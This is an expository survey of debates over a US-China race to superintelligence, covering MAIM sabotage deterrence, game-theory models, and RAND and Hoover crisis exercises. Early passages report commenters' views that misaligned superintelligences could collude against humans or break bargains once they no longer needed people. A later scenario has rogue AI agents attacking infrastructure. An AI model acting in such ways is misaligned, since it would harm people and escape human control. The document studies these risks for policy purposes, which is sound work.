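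Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned whether the leading AI could defeat everyone else so easily. He argued that if AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-best AI could use the same technology to protect people from biological weapons. He worried about the common assumption that the only hope is to build a single dominant AI and make sure it is aligned. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a single dominant AI was not the only path and said he wanted international coordination. He also conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story.

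But Kokotajlo thought that defenders six months behind the leading AI would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had an aligned AI. He doubted that any would, because he expected the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than three months, so it would fall behind the others before it finished.

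The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed acceptable, because an AI would need years to build the physical means to take over. If Davidson is right, being slightly behind matters much less than either government in AI 2027 believes, and a company would have time to do the extra alignment work. The committee's fear of falling behind is reasonable if Kokotajlo is right, even though acting on it leads to disaster in the scenario.

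Other commenters debated whether rival AIs would unite against humans. Lukas Finnveden thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together and share the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with humans against the rest in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could not enforce such a bargain, because the AI could break it once it no longer needed them.

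## Preventive sabotage and game-theory models of the race, 2025–2026

In AI 2027, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent's research but never stop it. A month before that scenario came out, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep any country from racing to superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

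In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics. Like Aschenbrenner, they think a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate even nuclear powers. But they doubt that any promise of good behaviour would reassure its rivals, which would see the project as a threat to their survival and sabotage it before it was finished. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much reason to start a project.

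Suppose Beijing learns that an American company is about to hand its research to thousands of AIs. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run. If the company carries on, China could shut down a data centre with an open cyberattack, then use missiles to destroy the building or its power supply. The top step of this "escalation ladder" is attacking targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives Washington a chance to back down before the next. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds harsher options, such as assassinating researchers or setting off a nuclear weapon high above America to destroy electronics, but thinks China is much less likely to use the more extreme ones.

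MAIM is a forecast that governments will sabotage dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone approves. It is also a recommendation that they make this sabotage more orderly by discussing what would provoke an attack, accepting inspections and not fortifying their data centres too heavily. Evidence that China would attack supports the forecast, but it doesn't show that America should limit its data centres' defences.

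For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to keep the peace, a government must be able to see a rival's project, recognise when it becomes dangerous and damage it badly enough, all without starting a larger war. Critics doubt that governments can meet any of these conditions.

### Recognising the danger in time

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of something worth attacking is an "intelligence recursion", the fully automated AI research that could cause an intelligence explosion.

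A company can automate its research one task at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event. If AI did 60 percent of the work in spring and 70 percent by autumn, China would have no obvious moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Setting an earlier threshold for action is also difficult, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and its abilities can keep growing after training in ways its developers don't foresee. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to track these changes.

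Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Governments could clarify their limits in talks, and if the talks failed, a small attack would show the other side that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold.

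The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how much damage is too much. With automated research, China might not know whether anything had happened. Still, a vague threat can make people careful. Delaney points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew NATO never would.

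There may also be too little time to escalate carefully. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years. But even a few months might not be enough. If spies need a month to confirm what is happening and the attacker spends three weeks on each of four steps, the whole process takes almost four months. MIRI's essay similarly argues that a government that waits until AIs are doing the research has waited until the last possible moment.

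Wildeford and Delaney write that a country might hide its data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is unlikely soon, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Specialists interviewed by Harris and Harris said much the same. So China could probably find the data centres, but it would still have to work out what the AI inside them could do.

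*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of an attack will give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments start with espionage and gradually move to agreed verification. That avoids the circularity only if the espionage is good enough to make the first threats credible.

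MAIM also reverses the usual advice about espionage. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want to lock down American labs, but under MAIM a project that rivals cannot see or reach is dangerous, because they may assume the worst. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not aim for SL5, the highest security level. But a state that could get in to sabotage a model might also be able to copy it. One defender of MAIM, replying online to Wildeford and Delaney, said that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the countries.

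### How much sabotage could achieve

MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would delay AI but not stop it. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a model's last good version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI companies use different kinds of hardware in many places, and their staff could switch off the power before an attack spread. In tabletop exercises the essay's author had joined, including the one based on AI 2027, the two countries often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development in a game, though he notes that the sample is limited.

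Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than that. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but only by spending time and money it needs to stay ahead.

A delay might be enough for a government that mainly fears its rival's lead. If America is six months ahead and an attack delays its project by six months, it loses its lead even though the project survives. But each country would then have a reason to attack whenever the other pulled ahead, which could lead to continual sabotage instead of the calm that MAIM is meant to bring.

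Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that ignores a threat of sabotage loses at worst its project, which it would also lose by giving in, so it might as well try. If superintelligence were worth 20 times what the project costs, and sabotage had a 90 percent chance of success, the attempt to build it would still be worth twice its cost on average. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of successful sabotage exceeded 95 percent. An attacker could instead threaten to punish the country in other ways, but according to MIRI's essay, such threats are more likely to escalate than attacks that only block the project.

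Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a rival insists on racing. They argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push the rival towards safer ones, and that a rival that fortified its data centres and refused all talks would reveal its intentions. Their answer is most convincing if a country can give up fully automated research and keep the rest of its AI industry. That country would then lose much less by holding back than by being bombed, so the symmetry that Rehman and colleagues describe would disappear.

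### Keeping the conflict limited

The country under attack can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Washington could strengthen their fear of nuclear war by promising massive retaliation in advance, which Wildeford and Delaney consider risky but not obviously worse than MAIM without clear thresholds.

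Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence is itself aggression, so sabotaging the attempt would be self-defence. Few governments see it that way today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, just as they changed to accommodate mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

They also think their critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear weapons. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM means disrupting a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter if nobody can tell who was responsible.

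However, anonymity causes a problem for another part of the proposal, because if Washington doesn't know who corrupted a training run, or thinks it was an accident, it can't learn from the attack what Beijing will not accept. The nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite is also a problem for their argument. If it has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres from the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

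Hendrycks and Khoja point out that many of the dangers would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM, because bad intelligence or a sudden breakthrough could still lead to a premature attack. This defends MAIM well as a forecast but less well as a recommendation, since data centres that are easy to attack might tempt a nervous government to strike early. Delaney, however, sees a benefit in leaving them exposed to hackers, because a government that can stop a project with a cyberattack has less need for missiles.

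A deal between Washington and Beijing would not cover other nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that one with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

MIRI's essay would keep the threat of force but move the threshold much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later. Others at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want America to prepare for whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.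 They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

### Delaney's odds

Delaney divides the forecast into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that America will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

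Delaney's estimates also imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out such attacks. If it does, they imply a 40 percent chance that America refuses to back down, which makes the overall chance of that outcome 17 percent. A refusal need not mean a world war, since America might just move its research into protected sites.

The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the steps affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight back, and America may not race openly if it expects China to attack. Raising each estimate by ten points brings the total to 39 percent, and lowering each by ten brings it to 15 percent.

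Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be desirable, comparing a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a long joint slowdown and an American race that China does not resist. Someone who thinks alignment is almost impossible without a pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy, or who dreads sharing the future with Beijing, might prefer the American race. Delaney recommends research on verification and alignment in either case.

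### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Game-theory models make some of these disagreements more precise. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave out sabotage and ask when two countries would choose to speed up AGI development. In the model, each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risk, and exactly one gets there first.

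The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser receives B. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces each country's payoff by c, the expected harm from misaligned AI, misuse or war.

Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the expected gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller, the game is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma and Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which each country holds back only if it expects the other to.

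For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 66, compared with 60 if both are careful, so each country has an incentive to accelerate. If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 56, so mutual caution can last.

If the losing country can steal the winner's AI model, coming second is less bad and B rises. At B = 60, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 16 to 8, so a shared cost of 10 is now enough to make caution stable. The kind of resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could have a similar effect by making it safer to come second. Theft could also increase c by spreading dangerous AI models, and that effect would have to be counted separately.

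Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace repeatedly, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. Until it arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI, which may depend on their pace. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these returns matter a great deal and the prize for coming first matters less.

With the numbers above and c at 10, the prize outweighs the danger by 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable when it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone; at 50 percent, it must earn at least 6 more. But a company that hurries may well earn more in the meantime, which would give it another reason to race.

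Countries can also punish each other for accelerating. Under one rule in the model, both stay careful until either accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is probably far away and both countries do better by staying careful than by both accelerating. But the punishment works only if each country can detect cheating, and it is useless once the cheater has AGI. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round. If that chance rises as AI improves, an agreement that was stable early on could become fragile later.

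### Sabotage, restraint and shared danger

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the countries' choices. In its first model, the United States and China would grow fastest economically if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, so neither can do better by stopping alone. Both countries carry out the sabotage and end up poorer, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will discourage racing.

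Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the situation less stable. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

Repeated play worsens outcomes in Root's model, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation. Repetition has no fixed effect in game theory. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the end is uncertain and far away, the fear of losing future cooperation can keep them cooperating.

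Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026) that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this is true only if c is large enough, and even then neither country should hold back if it expects the other to accelerate. Wagman also argues, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks a pact could provide this confidence without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

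The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the danger falls on the country that races. Both countries will hurry or attack if the main danger is that a rival wins, but restraint can become the better choice if racing also makes a catastrophe likely for the racer.

Models can also differ in whether one country can reduce the danger by itself. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries lose the full c if either accelerates, even if the careful country reaches AGI first, so holding back alone makes a country no safer. If they instead lost c only when a country that accelerated won, the result could change. With A, B and x as before and c at 60, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 2 by staying careful and 0 by accelerating. It would then do better to be careful whatever its rival did.

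### An illustration of how the odds change the game

The following scores are invented. Without a catastrophe, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A catastrophe subtracts 10 from each country's score, so a 10 percent chance of one lowers both average scores by 1. The last three columns show one country's average score for different chances of catastrophe.

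| What the countries do | No catastrophe | 10% with one racer, 20% with two | 30% with one racer, 40% with two | 30% with one racer, 60% with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

At 10 and 20 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a country a score of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival races. Telling the two governments that a race is dangerous would not help, because these scores already include the danger.

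At 30 and 40 percent, each country holds back if it expects the other to do so, since a payoff of 3 is better than 2. If it expects the other to race, it races too, since −2 is better than −3. This is again a trust dilemma. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare the competition over AI to the stag hunt, a game of this kind. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the rabbit.

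In the last column, the second racer adds so much danger that holding back is better even if the rival races. This is the easiest case for restraint, because neither country needs to trust the other. With these scores, it arises only if the second racer adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

Which game applies can also depend on the decision. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds alone can take advantage of its rival. But deciding whether to use them can be a stag hunt, because neither country wants to start a nuclear war if it expects the other not to.

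In a comment on the essay, its author describes a case the table leaves out. If a government values winning more than it fears losing, and thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, it may prefer a race to a joint pause. If both governments do, they have no reason to sign a treaty, however good the verification. Abraham and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that acceleration always has a shared cost and that the two countries have equal chances when they move at the same pace.

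They also assume that both governments see the same risks. Suppose American officials believe the 10 and 20 percent figures, while Chinese officials believe 30 and 40. The Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer mutual restraint, but if they know what the Americans believe, they will expect the Americans to race and will race too.

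## RAND's Day After AGI crisis exercises, 2025–2026

In the game-theory models, whether a country should race to AGI depends on how much it would gain by coming first and how dangerous the race would be. Officials would have to guess at both, probably in a hurry. RAND has explored how they might do so in a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI.

RAND first used the "Day After" format to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Its report *Strategic Information Warfare* describes another early exercise, which RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995, revising it along the way. The players faced a conflict with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia.

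### A two-hour meeting

A Day After AGI exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the President in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Players speak for their departments but don't have to imitate the real officeholders.

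The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. It has to pose an urgent threat to American security and mark a step towards transformative AI. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss courses of action proposed by their imaginary staffs and recommend one to the President. In the second turn the situation usually gets worse, and the players repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

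Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws and policies made in advance, so American policy will probably develop through a series of crises. RAND therefore uses these exercises to learn what officials would need to find out in a crisis, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans should already exist. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

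By October 2025, according to Girven, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND reported on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency in October 2025, and on Viral Uplift and Cyber Surprise in 2026. In November 2026 it added a report on 26 games about economic and social disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that players in nearly every one of those games warned that AGI could displace workers very quickly.

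Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise are the scenarios most directly about China.

### Two Moonshots

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

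RAND ran the scenario six times, with 60 to 96 players in total if the groups were the usual size. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players first had to decide how far to believe the technical claims. Spies might learn that Beijing had approved the money, but the 12-month deadline could be wrong even if China's leaders believed it. The American company was asking for help, so it would gain from being believed. Players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims from China or an American company for itself.

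They also wanted a framework for the government and AI companies to work together. To speed up American progress, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Sharing classified data would give Chinese spies another reason to break in, an added risk if the companies' security was as poor as Harris and Harris found.

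Players disagreed most about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to get there would have a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on how long the advantage would last also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

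Players also weighed the dangers of AI differently. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The players disagreed about two factors in the model by Abraham and colleagues, the prize for coming first and the shared danger, so they could hear the same briefing and make opposite recommendations.

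Some of the disagreement came from differing definitions of "AGI". Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require only that a system match humans at every intellectual task, while others emphasise its ability to become superhuman quickly. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' definitions affected how much time they thought was left to act. If a company announced that it had AGI, the President's advisers might therefore argue about what it had built.

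If both claims in the scenario were true, America would be up to a year ahead. Aschenbrenner hoped to use a lead of that size to make AI safe. The second turn could therefore make an American official less eager to hurry and more concerned with protecting the company's model. But an official who expected an intelligence explosion might think the most important part of the race had just begun.

### Cyber Surprise and the other crises

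In Cyber Surprise, China deploys an AI system for cyber operations that outmatches American defences. Over six runs, players favoured acquiring or disrupting the system, and building an American equivalent.

Here the Americans are behind and turn to theft and sabotage, which is nearly the reverse of AI 2027. Teams in Intelligence Rising behaved in much the same way, whichever country they played. A government's interest in stealing or sabotaging AI may therefore depend more on whether it is behind than on whether it is democratic.

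The players' preferred options could conflict. American spies would need covert access to the Chinese system to copy it, and using the same access to attack it would probably expose them. They would have to choose between copying and attacking, as China's agencies in AI 2027 have to choose which model to steal. An equivalent American system could search American networks for weaknesses before China exploited them, but it would take time to build. Meanwhile, China could retaliate for an attack on its system by using that system against the United States, whose defences are too weak to stop it.

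In July 2026, members of Congress took part in an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They weighed responses to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a simulated crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows whether China, a rogue AI or someone else is responsible. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would require them to forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. It would be very hard to do both. When players learned, a week later in the story, that the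 attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, all four groups wanted to work with China. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted a back channel to Beijing to exist before any such crisis, but also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos. In Viral Uplift, which had 119 players over ten runs, an accidentally released AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players feared hostile states in general and debated what might deter them. Players also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups most likely to misuse them.

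### The Hoover Institution's Taiwan game

Before the RAND series, the Hoover Institution ran a crisis game that was also an experiment. According to Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas in *AI GONE AWRY Game*, players from government, the military, industry and universities took part between August 2023 and November 2024. According to the archive's entry, the players had to decide how to use a new AI weapon system that links all the defences of an American aircraft carrier and its escorts and can fire without human approval.

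The Hoover Institution's briefing for players, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), sets the crisis in 2026. The United States promises Taiwan advanced missiles, and China responds with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. An American carrier group arrives near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese maritime militia boats crowd its ships and fire on a helicopter. The group's commander asks to switch on an AI system that nobody has yet used in a crisis. In fully autonomous mode, the system makes the ships' defences 25 to 30 percent more effective.

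The players are the deputies of cabinet members and other senior officials, and they advise the President on whether and how to use the system. The President's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. In the second move, whatever the players advised, the President has used the system and it has misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The players must then recommend a response.

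Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, analysed the choices of 214 experts in 48 teams. The designers randomly told each team that the system's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had much or little training. For the second move, they also randomly assigned whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. This made eight combinations, with about six teams in each.

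China's attitude had a statistically significant effect on the human teams' decisions, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Each comparison had about 24 teams per side, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy or training. The result matters for RAND's exercises because it shows that experts' recommendations change when the script changes China's attitude.

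Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate the same game. For each set-up, a model simulated 80 games with teams of six, writing out the players' discussion as well as their decisions. The table compares the results. An action counts as matching if there was no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the human teams chose it.

| Players | Matching actions, out of 21 | Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
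|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels. Giving it the President's priorities, which include avoiding escalation, made it fire more often. A count that weights every action equally can therefore hide the most important difference.

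The simulated discussions were also a poor substitute for real ones. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to discuss the problem until they agreed. When Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as strict pacifists, and then as aggressive sociopaths, the decisions did not differ significantly. If such descriptions don't change a model's decisions, an instruction to think like a member of China's Politburo might not either.

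These models are long out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a war game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation, based on earlier studies. The countries at first avoided war, but there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson say that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate.

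### How the design shapes the answers

No team plays China in the Day After exercises, and RAND writes both turns in advance. So players in Two Moonshots who wanted to obstruct China's programme never had to face Beijing's response, and players in Cyber Surprise could recommend disrupting a Chinese weapon without anyone using that weapon against them.

The same problem affects the players' hopes for cooperation in Robot Insurgency. Players could blame China in the first turn and recommend sending forces towards Taiwan, then learn a week later that a rogue AI was responsible and ask for Beijing's help. Real Chinese leaders would have spent that week watching an American mobilisation and might refuse to talk, but nobody in the exercise can refuse on their behalf.

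In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution ran a game in which a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists in Washington played Chinese leaders. The journalist Joshua Keating, who played a Chinese general, described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). An AI-enabled defence system again caused the crisis, but this time the players had to see it from Beijing's side. They were still Americans imagining Chinese decisions, and many players in Intelligence Rising were likewise Westerners doing so.

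CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes another game, in which an AI agent played China. The agent first disrupted the contractors that move American military supplies. When the American side kept trying to defend everything at once, it attacked unprotected software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. Commanders base decisions on information from that software, so corrupting it can do damage before anyone notices. An opponent that looks for gaps in this way can surprise players more than a script can. It may also have habits that no Chinese commander shares, which is the problem Lamparth and colleagues found with models in the American roles.

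The Day After method can also be used with players who aren't American. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes Day After exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of their countries' cabinets. RAND could give the Two Moonshots briefing to one group playing the American cabinet and another playing China's leaders, then base each group's second turn on the other's decisions. This would make the exercise longer and harder to organise, but it could show whether the two sides provoke each other.

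RAND also chooses the crisis, and the players have to accept it. Two Moonshots begins after Beijing has decided to race, so the players' discussions cannot show whether it would. RAND focused Robot Insurgency on loss of control because the possible harm was so large, so the players' alarm is not evidence of how likely a rogue AI is. RAND explores a wider range of outcomes in a separate report on eight possible futures with AGI.

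The exercises also give players more certainty than they might have in a real crisis. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players get confirmation that AI agents carried out the attack. Real investigators might still disagree after a week, and the President would have to choose between confronting China and asking for its help without knowing which was right. The first turn captures this problem well, but it lasts only part of an afternoon.

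Of the 50 people who played in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while in another all 11 had worked in government. Every group wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, so that finding doesn't depend on having only analysts or only officials among the players.

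RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, and then for others whose agencies AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by earlier invitees or its own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Officials who consider AGI a fantasy, or who have never thought about it, were probably less likely to come. A real Principals Committee could include several of them, and they might spend much of the meeting doubting that the crisis was real.

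In a two-hour meeting with 13 or 14 players, each has at most about nine minutes to speak. People under such pressure tend to use what they already know. When players in Robot Insurgency couldn't tell which infrastructure to protect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. The common suggestions in Two Moonshots, investment and looser energy rules, are also familiar tools. Players might need more than one afternoon to take an unfamiliar idea seriously, such as the promise of autonomy that the Intelligence Rising facilitators came to support.

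How RAND records the meetings narrows the results further. Its notetakers listen for key issues, missing capabilities and missing plans, so every report lists things the government should have. Players can ask for these without giving anything up. A real official who wanted faster attribution of cyberattacks, backup power systems and a back channel to Beijing would have to decide which to pay for first, and Congress or China might object.

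The short format also lets RAND repeat a scenario with very different groups, including senior officials who may spend two hours on a war game but would never spend a week. The exercise is useful if officials learn that they have no way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, even if nothing like Two Moonshots ever happens. Girven also describes the runs as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves too fast for them to understand it. That claim is harder to support, because the groups differed in many ways and RAND changed the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs.

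Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their scenario with some of the missing capabilities, such as a rapid way to trace a cyberattack, to see which of them help. RAND could learn more if it assigned groups to the different versions at random, as the Hoover Institution did. For example, it could tell half of the Two Moonshots groups that experts expect China to need five years instead of one, or that Beijing has offered inspections along with its announcement. Comparing their recommendations with those of the other groups would show how much the case for racing depends on the deadline or on the lack of an offer of inspections.

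## Scenarios that question whether China is racing, 2025–2026

RAND's Two Moonshots begins with Beijing deciding to reach AGI within 12 months. In AI 2027, China's leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026, and Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to "wake up" to superintelligence. All three scenarios come from people working in the United States and assume that China wants to develop such systems first, or soon will. If China mainly wants something else from AI, an American project to beat it might prompt it to start racing.

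Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, titled a paper on the race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote him in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* on what the strong version of the race story assumes. Among other things, it assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep or increase its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but a government will race for this reason only if it also believes that such a point exists.

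Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power. Under the "extinction" doctrine, humans lose control of it. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power between countries. A government that held this view would want AI in its factories and hospitals quickly, and would care much less about being a few months behind.

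### The case that China wants something else

The research firm Rhodium Group thinks China is competing mainly on deployment. According to its paper *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the Chinese cabinet's 2025 "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by about the end of the decade. The targets are vague and hard to measure, but they concern how widely people use AI rather than how powerful it becomes.

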